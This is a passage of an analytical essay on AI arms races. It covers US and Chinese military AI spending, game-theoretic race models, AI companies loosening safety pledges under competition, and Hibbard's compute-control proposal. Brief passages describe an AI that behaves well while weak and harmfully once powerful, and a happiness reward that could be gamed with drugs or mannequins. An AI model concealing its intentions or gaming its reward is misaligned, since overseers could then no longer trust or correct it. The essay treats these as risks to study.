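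The United States responded by putting pressure on Israel, the supplier. The Israeli newspaper *Haaretz* reported that Washington had suspended cooperation on a new fighter and on equipment for ground troops. In August 2005 the two governments agreed to consult each other about future arms sales, as *U.S., Israel Agree To Consult on Future Israeli Weapons Sales* describes. Israeli officials suspected that such complaints often had more to do with protecting American arms companies from competition.

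China's purchase of the Harpy drone alarmed the United States once it became known, but the Americans didn't need to match it because they were far ahead and could put pressure on the seller. Blocking a sale may stop a race from developing, but it also gives the buyer a reason to learn to make the weapon. Shichor thought China would do so sooner or later. China later displayed a drone, the ASN-301, that looks very much like the Harpy.

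### What China was reacting to

China provides the best evidence of a reaction in these years, although only a small part of that reaction concerned AI. In 1986 four Chinese scientists, worried partly by President Reagan's missile-defence plans, had persuaded Deng Xiaoping to start a national technology programme, which became known as the 863 Programme. It paid for research on intelligent computers and robots, among many other things. Chinese officers then saw in the 1991 Gulf War what sensors and guided weapons could do to a large, old-fashioned army like their own.

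China's official defence budget grew by more than 10 percent in most years between 2000 and 2007, and American spending also rose steeply after 2001. Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race requires both rapid growth in spending and competition between the two rivals as its cause. The growth rates could qualify, but the rivalry drove China's spending much more than America's. China was preparing for a possible war over Taiwan in which the United States might intervene, while the United States was paying for wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

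Robots played little part in this. There is little public evidence that Section 220 or DARPA's desert races made Chinese generals spend more. A Chinese science foundation started an annual contest for driverless cars in 2009, evidently inspired by DARPA's, but copying a good competition doesn't imply fear of an attack.

The claim that military AI spending had started an arms race between states was wrong for 2000–2007. But Sharkey was making a forecast, and seven years is a short time to judge it.

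### From the third offset to China's AI plan

In November 2014 Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel announced a search for new technologies that he expected to become a "third offset strategy". An offset strategy uses better technology to make up for an enemy's greater numbers. The first relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and the second on guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. Hagel said China and Russia had been modernising their forces while the United States was fighting insurgents. His deputy, Robert Work, soon put AI and autonomy at the centre of the strategy.

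Here the United States was openly responding to other countries, but not to their AI. The Pentagon was worried mainly about long-range missiles that could keep American ships and aircraft away from China's coast. China had built many of those missiles in response to American aircraft carriers and guided weapons, so the two countries were already competing before AI became part of the competition.

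Eight months later, AI and robotics researchers published an open letter on autonomous weapons through the Future of Life Institute, an organisation concerned with catastrophic risks. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* quotes their central question, "whether to start a global AI arms race or to prevent it from starting". They thought a race would be "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead. Work was already urging the Pentagon to push ahead, though he emphasised machines that helped people rather than replaced them.

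Elsa Kania, an American analyst, found in 2017 that the Chinese armed forces drew heavily on American military plans, including the third offset, in their early thinking about AI. They were just as interested in AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind that beat Lee Sedol, a champion of the board game Go, in March 2016. Chinese officers discussed what the win meant for command in war. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957.

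In July 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to catch up with the leading countries in AI by 2020 and to become the world's main centre for it by 2030, with a core industry worth a trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The plan noted that other major countries regarded AI as important to national security. It was mostly an industrial plan, but it also called for military uses such as supporting commanders' decisions.

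American officials then began to cite China's AI. The sequence, with the reasons officials gave at the time or later, looks like this:

| Date | Event | What it was mainly a response to |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Hagel announces the search for a third offset | Chinese and Russian military modernisation |
| April 2017 | The Pentagon starts Project Maven | More drone footage than analysts could watch |
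| July 2017 | China publishes its AI plan | Foreign progress in AI, and the need for economic growth |
| 2018 | The Pentagon sets up an AI centre and writes an AI strategy | Chinese and Russian investment in military AI |
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China | Fear of their use by China's armed forces |
| August 2023 | The Pentagon starts Replicator, a plan for thousands of cheap drones | China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops |

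Maven, which became the most important American military AI system, is an exception. It began three months before China published its plan, and Jack Shanahan, the general who helped to create it, told The New York Times in *The Escalating Global A.I. Arms Race* that it was meant to deal with data that nobody could make sense of.

After 2017, however, it is hard to deny that each government was reacting to the other. The Georgetown researcher Emelia Probasco examined thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents and found that China was building systems that mirrored American ones. It was trying to copy, for example, the Joint Fires Network, an American programme that would let a drone in one part of the world direct an attack launched from another.

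The fastest reaction was to a parade in September 2025, where China displayed drones designed to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. American officials told The New York Times that the Pentagon had concluded it was behind. Officials pressed companies to hurry, and the following March the American company Anduril began making similar drones at a factory in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule. One defence official described this as part of an effort to close the gap with China.

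The US Air Force had already chosen Anduril to develop the drone in 2024, so the parade at most brought production forward. The officials were anonymous, and naming a rival is a reliable way to get money from Congress, as DARPA's supporters had found with Japan in 1983. But opening a factory early because of a threat is a real response, even if officials exaggerate the threat.

Governments seem to have reacted more to events they could watch than to budgets. China's military accounts are largely secret, and American AI spending is spread over so many programmes that even American officials struggle to total it. A parade, a war or a televised game of Go is much easier to interpret, though the interpretation may be wrong, since a drone paraded on a lorry may not work.

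### Scharre's case against an arms race

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons. In 2021 he argued that the United States and China were competing over military AI but were not in an arms race. The two countries met parts of Wallace's definition, since they were roughly comparable in strength and each planned its defence with the other in mind, but they did not meet its test of spending. Bloomberg Government had estimated that the Pentagon spent about $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal 2020, or roughly 0.7 percent of a budget of more than $700 billion.

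AI spending could have been doubling every year and still have made up only 0.7 percent of the budget. But such a small programme could hardly have produced the growth in total spending that Wallace had in mind, since doubling the $5 billion would have raised the whole budget by only 0.7 percent. To lift the budget's growth from 5 to 10 percent in a single year, the Pentagon would have had to spend an extra $35 billion on AI, seven times what it was already spending.

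Scharre thought "security dilemma" was a better description than "arms race". He pointed to poison gas in the First World War, which Germany developed partly because it feared French work on gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither side gained much advantage. He also wanted officials to stop talking about an arms race, in case the phrase encouraged other countries to rush.

Like Scharre, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who had worked on autonomous weapons, compares AI to electricity. He told The New York Times in 2026 that nobody talks about an electricity arms race. The comparison works for AI as a whole but is less helpful for a drone that picks its own targets, because the drone is itself a weapon.

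More seriously, a budget share is a poor measure of how much a technology matters. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion of the roughly $300 billion the United States spent on the Second World War. That is about 0.7 percent, the same share as AI in Scharre's estimate. Wallace's test, applied to the bomb in 1944, would have shown nothing unusual, though a nuclear arms race was about to begin.

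Software makes this problem worse. If a country improves the targeting software in 10,000 drones it already owns, its forces may become much more dangerous while its budget barely changes.

Scharre was right that military AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race in 2021. But a government could spend little and still bring about the surprise attack that Gubrud feared or the loss of human control that Adams feared. Scharre shared Adams's fear and described a possible "arms race in speed".

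Scharre still held this view in October 2025. He told Rodriguez in an interview that AI made up about 1 percent of the American defence budget and that the real competition was over which armed forces could adopt it best. The Pentagon asked for much more money six months later.

### The budget request for 2027

The Trump administration asked Congress for about $1.5 trillion for defence in fiscal 2027, an increase of about 42 percent. The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million the year before. According to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026), this was thought to be the largest one-year increase for any defence programme or office. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports that the office had absorbed Replicator, whose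 drones were intended particularly for the Pacific.

An increase of about 240 times sounds like the start of a race, but part of it is bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought all the department's work on unmanned systems under one heading for the first time, including training and maintenance. Nor is it all for AI. Military Times' *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (2026) gives this breakdown of the main $53.6 billion:

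| Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems | $16.9 billion |
| Defending against other countries' unmanned systems | $14.4 billion |
| Supplying forces under attack | $13.5 billion |
| Getting autonomous systems to work together | $4.5 billion |
| Institutions and staff | $4.3 billion |

The $4.5 billion is probably the closest of these to spending on AI itself, and it is 0.3 percent of the defence request. The administration also wanted $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Together with the full $53.6 billion, that is nearly $100 billion, or almost 7 percent of the request.

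The Department of War's labels differ between its own budget documents. Its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists another $20.6 billion for "other autonomous and remotely operated systems". Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* gives the same figure for defences against unmanned systems, and calls it a fivefold increase.

On the widest count, the increase comes close to an arms race by Scharre's test. An extra $100 billion would have raised the whole defence budget by more than 9 percent, and Wallace's arms races begin at 10 percent. This figure overstates the change, because some of the money would have gone to existing programmes and the department described the $53.6 billion as a multi-year investment. More than three-quarters of the total increase was for other things, such as ships, munitions and missile defence.

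Congress may never approve most of the money. The administration put the $53.6 billion and the $46 billion into a reconciliation bill, which could have passed the Senate without Democratic votes. On 5 December 2026 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, acknowledged that this would probably not work, though he still hoped to reach $1.5 trillion by other means, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*. The Senate's defence bill includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, about 0.6 percent of its total. If Congress settles on a similar amount, the share will be close to the one Scharre reported in 2021.

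However, Chinese planners can read the request and see what the Pentagon would like to build before Congress acts. They can also read the reasons. The overview book cites China's "historic" military build-up, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* names China first in a list of "increasingly aligned adversaries". In 2000 Warner and Kresa had asked for unmanned vehicles without naming any country that was building its own.

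### What China spends and says

Chinese figures are much harder to find. The government announced a 7.2 percent increase in its defence budget for 2025, the same as in the two previous years. That rate is above what Wallace considered normal but below his threshold for an arms race. CSET, where Probasco works, estimated in 2021 that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Some researchers told The New York Times in 2026 that Chinese and American spending on military AI was comparable. Nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure, and countries may assume the worst when they cannot see a rival's budget.

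The American and Chinese governments describe the competition differently in public. President Xi Jinping said in 2024 that technology would be the "main battleground" of geopolitical competition, but a spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington called for "a prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Hegseth told the American armed forces in January 2026 to "accelerate like hell". American officials also say that China is developing groups of drones that can coordinate attacks without human input, so the softer Chinese language is not evidence of restraint.

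### The money came from companies

Most of the early writers expected governments, scientists or small groups to develop the most powerful machines. Even Joy, who saw that companies were driving the new technologies, thought small groups would be able to build them.

Hibbard came closest, because he named companies as well as governments. His guess that the most powerful AIs would need computers costing $5 billion looked extravagant in 2003. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent more than $350 billion in 2025 on data centres and other equipment, much of it for AI. The Pentagon requested a little over $13 billion for autonomous systems that year, so the four companies spent at least 25 times as much.

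Scharre argued that company spending weakens the case for calling this an arms race, since most of it has nothing to do with weapons. That fairly describes what the companies intend, but a model built for office workers can also rank targets, as Claude did in the war with Iran, and almost none of the model's development cost appears in a defence budget. Military spending figures therefore leave out much of what makes armed forces more capable. Counting all company spending would be just as misleading, because it would include chatbots that are not used as weapons.

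Because companies also fund AI research, governments react to projects that were not meant to frighten a foreign government. AlphaGo, a company's research project, seems to have impressed Beijing at least as much as any Pentagon programme. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model, and President Trump called it a "wake-up call" for American industry.

The American restrictions on chips resemble the Harpy dispute in that the United States tried to stop a rival from buying a technology in which it or its allies were ahead. But the Harpy was a weapon with one military customer in China, while civilian companies buy most AI chips. Restrictions that American officials justify as a limit on China's armed forces can therefore look to Beijing like an attack on China's whole economy. They have also given China a strong reason to make its own chips.

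If the two governments cut their military AI programmes, most spending on AI would now remain in place. Companies would keep building larger models to compete with each other, and each government would still worry about what the other might do with them. Such cuts could slow the race if defence spending had started it.

Governments are also becoming more active. China has drawn private companies into military work through a policy it calls civil-military fusion. In December 2026, Hegseth urged Congress to "empower American companies to leapfrog in superintelligence or risk peril", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget*. He was speaking at the California defence forum where Hagel had announced his search for a third offset.

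## Does racing make builders less careful?

The "build it first" argument works only if a careful builder stays careful while rivals catch up. In 2001, Yudkowsky briefly considered this in *Creating Friendly AI* and was fairly relaxed about it. He expected safety to take less than a tenth as much programming as everything else, so a project that skipped it would save little time, and differences in money and talent between projects would easily outweigh the saving.

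Yudkowsky made an exception for a world with far more computing power than anyone needs to build an AI. Programmers could then let a computer evolve one by trying enormous numbers of designs and keeping whatever worked. Safety would become the slowest part of the job, so a project that skimped on it would finish ahead of the others. He wrote that humanity might survive this with ten leading projects "but not a hundred".

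He gave no calculation, but a simple example shows why the number of projects matters. If each project independently has a 5 percent chance of cheating, the chance that none of them cheats is 60 percent with ten projects and 0.6 percent with a hundred.

Yudkowsky also wanted a self-improving AI to stop and wait for its programmers. In one version, it would call them after 50,000 unobserved changes and halt completely after 51,000. Even if this takes little programming, waiting takes time, and he advised keeping the delay short compared with the gaps between projects. A team with a two-year lead can spend a month checking its machine, but the same delay could lose the race for a team that is only two weeks ahead.

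He derived the estimate of a tenth from his own theory of Friendly AI. He later stopped believing that anyone knew how to make a superintelligence safe, so the estimate has little support.

### Shulman's winner-take-all race

Some people had argued that AI regulation would fail because governments compete with each other, and sometimes compared this to the failure to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, asked how far that comparison held. He then outlined a longer paper with Stuart Armstrong, who also worked on the risks of AI.

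Shulman and Armstrong worried mainly about an "intelligence explosion", in which AIs design better AIs and all technology advances much faster. They were not very worried about AI in weapons, because a country slightly behind in drones could still defend itself with older weapons, including nuclear ones. In an intelligence explosion, a country that began even a few months late might end up many generations of technology behind, and the leader might be able to disarm it. Gaps between the first five nuclear powers were much longer than a few months. They tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, so the shortest gap was about three years, even though Soviet spies had copied American work and British scientists had taken part in it.

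The winner of an AI arms race would keep most of the benefit, while an accident could kill everyone. Each country therefore has a reason to accept more risk than the countries would want collectively. Shulman and Armstrong also described the shortcuts countries might take. More computing power lets an AI think faster or run more copies of itself, which speeds up research but makes it impossible for people to supervise the work in detail. An AI that makes decisions at that speed also needs very general methods, which are harder to predict.

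They added that the governments most optimistic about the risks would be the most likely to take the lead. A government that was careless from the start could therefore win the race, even if racing made nobody less careful.

### Could an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

The physicists at Los Alamos famously had to consider whether the decisive weapon they were building might destroy the world. Joy criticized them for going ahead despite, by his account, a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, though that figure is doubtful.

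In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, told Horgan how physicists had checked whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Edward Teller raised the question with a small group of physicists at Berkeley in 1942. The bomb's heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, which would release more heat and perhaps spread the reaction. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to go and tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe worked on the problem and found the reaction "incredibly unlikely", and Emil Konopinski later reached the same answer with much more detailed calculations. At the first test in July 1945, Enrico Fermi took bets on the end of the world as a joke, while Bethe worried only that a part he had helped to design would fail.

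The figure of three in a million comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck. She reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been higher than that, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes Bethe's reply: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* doubts that any meaningful calculation could have produced Buck's figure. But Compton apparently never corrected her, so he probably did say something like it.

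If Bethe's account is right, the physicists did not knowingly risk destroying the world to beat Germany. Shulman and Armstrong conclude that the case is fairly weak evidence of whether leaders would give up a decisive weapon to avoid a catastrophe, because nobody had to make that choice. They also point out that the formal written analysis dates from 1946, too late to have served as a safeguard.

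The case does show that people in a race will stop to check a danger if checking takes little effort. A few physicists needed only some time and physics they already understood to settle the question. Nobody can settle the risk from a superintelligence that way. An AI builder in a hurry can always find someone who thinks the risk is small, and no calculation will prove that person wrong.

Compton's supposed limit, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, was also very strict by the standards of the AI debate, in which Yudkowsky gave 20 percent as an example of a risk worth taking. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that limit amounts to an average of about 7,000 deaths.

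### The model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the argument into a short mathematical model. Several teams are racing to build the first powerful AI, and the race works like this:

1. Each team has a capability, c, which chance sets anywhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
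3. The team with the highest c − s wins and builds the AI.
4. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team counts its own success as 1, a disaster as 0, and another team's success as 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0, teams don't mind who wins, and when it is 1, they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out values of e above 1, at which teams would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

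The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. A team that drops all its precautions adds 1 to its score. If µ is 5, the teams' capabilities can differ by as much as 5, so cutting corners will seldom change the winner. If µ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally capable, and the winner depends almost entirely on which team cuts more corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. In one case, two teams have full enmity (e = 1), µ = 1, and neither team knows how capable either of them is. If both start with safety at 0.8 and one cuts it by 0.01, that team's chance of winning rises by about 1 percentage point. Each extra win is worth 0.8, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because the half of races it would have won anyway are now slightly riskier. The gain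 is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same.

As safety falls, a win is worth less, so a team gains less from cutting safety further. The gain equals the loss when safety reaches 0.5, where the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Each team then gets 0.25 on average, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed completely safe.

With n teams, the same reasoning gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

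If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rival's, the formula for safety becomes s = x/(en − e + 1). With two teams and e = 1, each team sets its safety at half its capability. The more capable team always wins. Its capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the chance of disaster is 67 percent.

If the teams know everything about each other, only the leader's margin in capability, Δ, matters, and the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e. For example, if e is 1 and the capabilities are 0.8 and 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. This gives it a score of 0.5, which the other team could match only by dropping every precaution and guaranteeing a disaster. The capabilities of two random teams differ by one-third on average, so with e still at 1, the chance of disaster is again 67 percent.

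### More rivals and more information

The formulas give these chances of disaster in six cases:

| µ | Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

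Lower enmity and a higher µ both reduce the risk. More teams usually increase it, except in the last two rows, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks there, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five teams.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's skill, even their own. It is less clear whether teams that know their own skill should also know their rivals'. When enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot, this extra knowledge makes everyone safer. When skill matters more, it makes them less safe, because a leader who can see a close rival will drop its precautions.

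Yudkowsky's comparison of ten projects with a hundred fits the model surprisingly well. If µ is 10, enmity is at its maximum and no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, ten teams take no risks, while a hundred teams have a 90 percent chance of disaster. But Yudkowsky worried about a single project cheating, whereas in the model every team cuts back equally on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams, building trust between them, and favouring kinds of research in which cutting corners gains little. They also argued that ignorance was a fairly realistic assumption, since in 2013 nobody knew how hard AI would be or which approach would work. That has become much less true. Companies now test each other's models within days of release, so the case of ignorance, the safest in the table, no longer applies to them.

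The model is simple, and its percentages are not forecasts. Each team chooses once and cannot react to what the others do. The answer also depends heavily on µ, and nobody knows its right value for AI.

### Reasons to be careful anyway

In the model, safety slows teams down, but sometimes it also makes a product better. A reader discussing the model under *AI arms race*, on the LessWrong forum, pointed out that a system needs some kinds of safety to work in the real world at all. A driverless car that recognises pedestrians, for example, is both safer and easier to sell. If all safety were like this, racing would increase it.

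Some safety measures slow a team down. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, take two examples from Bostrom. A team may have to pause when its AI is nearly finished, because only then can it develop the controls. A safe version may also run more slowly or do less than an unsafe one. A team in a close race will be tempted to skip the pause and build the unsafe version, and better sales will not make up for losing the race.

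Armies have their own reason to be careful, because an unreliable weapon may kill the soldiers who use it. The Patriot shootings led the Defense Science Board to recommend more human control, and South Korea halted its plan for sentry guns after a year of disappointing tests. But this caution works best on failures that appear in tests or hurt the army's own side. Shulman and Armstrong warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and do great harm once it was powerful, and an ordinary weapons trial would not reveal that.

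Vold and Harris also note that a team with a big lead can be careful without losing the race. In the model, too, the leader's safety rises with its margin. But this only helps if the leader knows it is ahead. Germany had mostly given up on an atomic bomb by 1942, according to Inside Science, but the Manhattan Project kept racing against it for three more years. The United States was far ahead but didn't know it, so its lead didn't make it more careful.

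Hostility may also slow everyone down. Bostrom had argued that rival teams would not share what they learned about controlling AI. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, replied that they would not share what they learned about building it either. They would have fewer safety ideas but more time to find them, and he could not tell which effect was larger. This is a fair point about secretive governments, but it applies less to companies, whose researchers change jobs and whose products anyone can study.

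### Rivals who can react

Economists have recently modeled developers who watch each other and adjust their plans. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies, each deciding when to stop developing a technology that could destroy them both. Neither goes past a certain point if each can see immediately that the other has stopped. If they find out slowly enough, both may continue until the disaster happens, because stopping first only gives the rival a lead. Both may also continue if each thinks the other might be a company that never stops.

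Information usually helps in this model and does harm in the 2013 model, but the two results concern different information. In the 2013 model, teams learn how capable their rivals are, and so how hard they have to push. Here, a company learns that its rival has stopped, which gives it a reason to stop too, but only if it can still react. Even then, more openness is not always better, because when trust is middling, a company that can quickly check on its rival may prefer to wait for the rival to stop first.

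In a second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let the companies slow down and speed up again. They assume that safety research advances at a steady rate and that danger begins when AI gets ahead of it. The companies race when the danger is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high, even without a government forcing them to. At intermediate levels of danger, they may do either, depending on what each expects of the other. Keeping to a safe pace is harder if companies can hide their best systems for a while, because one can build up a lead before the other notices.

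Here "high" means high enough to outweigh the extra profit from racing, since the companies in this model count only their own lost profits. Suppose both companies' profits grow by 20 percent a year if they race and by 5 percent if they keep pace with safety. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant once AI gets ahead of safety, keeping pace is more profitable only when that risk exceeds about 15 percent. Most people would want the companies to slow down at a much lower risk.

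*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI laboratories. Each laboratory always devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety research and chooses how much to devote to making AI more capable. In the model, the racing laboratories take 18 months to get from an AI that can automate programming to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that suited all three, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 percent to about 4 percent because safety research would have years longer to accumulate.

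The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the competition so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed, so we can't use the model to judge whether companies are really racing that hard. It is more useful for comparing remedies. Making every laboratory spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety while it keeps racing lowers the risk only to 54 percent. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down too, but by less.

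Gan finds that laboratories would slow to the pace they would choose if they coordinated, provided they all published their discoveries about capability immediately, since none could then get ahead. In practice, companies publish late and withhold a lot, and foreign rivals would read whatever they published.

### People and language models in a race

Experiments might show whether real people behave like the teams in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 people to play a racing game for money. In each round, a player chose either Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20 percent chance of ending each round. Unsafe choices raised the chance that a player who won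 or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

The results did not support the predictions Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance. Players facing a risk of up to 90 percent were about as reckless as those facing up to 60 percent, and a separate test of how much players liked taking risks did not predict their choices. The opponent's behavior mattered more. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe nearly doubled if the opponent had just done so.

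The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. Players who were behind tended to take more risks, but in the fullest analyses the effect barely reached statistical significance in one version and did not reach it in another. Fernández Domingos and Han also looked for these patterns after their original predictions failed, so somebody ought to repeat the experiment.

The game is a limited guide to AI because a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risks, while an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The experiment also had no group that played alone, so it can show how people respond to a rival's choices, but not whether competition made the players less careful overall.

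*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) had advanced language models play the same game and found that the models adopted more extreme policies than people did. That could matter if companies or governments start asking such models how hard to race.

### What companies have done

AI companies have been open about how competitors affect their safety promises. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm. In the new version, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It also promised to announce any such change and to keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

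Anthropic went further in February 2026. In 2023 it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. It now dropped the promise to do this on its own, using the "build it first" argument that the world could end up less safe if a careful developer stopped while others carried on.

Both companies cited competitors' behaviour as a reason for weakening their commitments. This is about as direct as such evidence gets, but it concerns what they promised rather than how careful they were. A company could drop a promise it would never have had to keep and still spend as much on safety as before. Blaming a rival is also convenient, so the stated reason may not be the real one.

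The heads of these companies say they would rather go slower. *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would support a pause if every competitor also paused, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said such a deal would be very hard to enforce. In September, Amodei called for "pacing the frontier", meaning slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back international work on the tools needed to slow AI down. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

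Companies can easily say they would stop if everyone else did. But their statements fit the models in which each company would like to slow down but is afraid to go first, and fit badly with the idea that competition has no effect on caution.

Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. It contains no penalties and does not limit how fast they develop AI. Gan expects the audits to lower the risk somewhat but not to slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from getting ahead.

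### What armies have done

There is much less evidence about armed forces. Officials certainly want speed, and they could waive the Pentagon's review of an autonomous weapon because of a rival's progress. But they can want speed without skipping tests, and neither the Patriot shootings nor the Minab strike happened because American forces were trying to keep up with another country's AI.

Some officers have at least accepted the reasoning that leads to a race. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the armed forces might try to prevent it because of the danger. The consensus was that they would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. This was a classroom discussion, held in 2010 or earlier, and it did not set policy.

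Companies publish their safety policies, so outsiders can compare one version with the next, but armies publish few of their test results. If an army dropped a safety test to keep up with a rival, the public would probably not find out until the weapon failed.

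## Could limits on military AI be checked?

If a government promised to limit its military AI, its rivals would have to take much of that promise on trust. Arms-control agreements usually reduce this problem through verification, in which each party checks that the others are complying. Gubrud and Joy had both called for inspections but wrote little about what an inspector should look for inside a computer. Bill Hibbard and Jürgen Altmann were more specific, and researchers are still working on versions of their ideas.

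### Hibbard's draft regulation

Yudkowsky had asked for one regulation detailed enough to enforce, and claimed that no one who wanted to regulate AI had been able to write one. Hibbard (2003) replied on 29 May in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. His rule would require any machine that could learn and could perform at least 10¹⁵ (a million billion) mathematical operations per second to start with "human happiness" as its only goal. He counted a machine as learning if its responses changed over time.

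Hibbard guessed the speed limit from the opinions of various experts. He wanted it high enough not to restrict ordinary programs and low enough to cover anything much more intelligent than a person. He set it at 25 times the speed of Japan's Earth Simulator, then the fastest computer in the world. He gave the Earth Simulator as an example of where machine intelligence would first appear. Owners of harmless learning programs that needed more speed could apply for an exemption and let inspectors see how they used the extra speed.

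In the strict version of Hibbard's plan, only a government project could build such machines. Because chip factories were much less common than chips, he proposed building controls into the chips when they were made. Every chip faster than a thousandth or a ten-thousandth of the threshold would contain a control that detected when the chip was working with many others on a single problem, and shut it down unless the owner had an inspection certificate. Hibbard took this idea from an industry scheme, which he opposed, for building copyright protection into chips. The government could also keep the fastest chips off the open market and allow them only in inspected computing centres. A milder version would license private projects and place inspectors in their design teams.

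He covered the rest of the world in two sentences. Treaties would prohibit the military use of learning machines above the threshold, and a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would coordinate inspections.

Hibbard knew the plan had gaps. Somebody might reach human-level intelligence with a ten-thousandth of the computing power he expected. Or Saddam Hussein, who was then in hiding, might spend his truckloads of $100 bills on a million PlayStation 2 games consoles. Each console performed about 6 billion operations a second, too few to need the special control, but a million of them together would have reached six times the threshold.

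Hibbard argued that an illegal project would be hampered by having to hide its computers and staff, in reply to the common complaint that rules favour whoever ignores them. He admitted that nobody could prevent outlaw AI entirely, and he called countries without regulation "a disturbing problem". He hoped that democracies would develop AI first because they were richer, which is an argument for winning a race rather than for a treaty.

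### The trouble with "human happiness"

Under Hibbard's rule, experts in human behaviour would train a program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and that program would supply the machine's rewards. In a passage Hibbard quoted in his reply the next day, Yudkowsky objected that a drug could satisfy this measure, and so could "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". The machine would seem to work as long as it was too weak to replace people with mannequins.

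Hibbard answered that only a stupid machine would make this mistake. He expected an intelligent one to learn to connect happiness with family, freedom and worthwhile work, much as a baby's liking for warmth and milk grows into love for its mother. He said he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice but had never thought of replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

I think that reply misses the objection.

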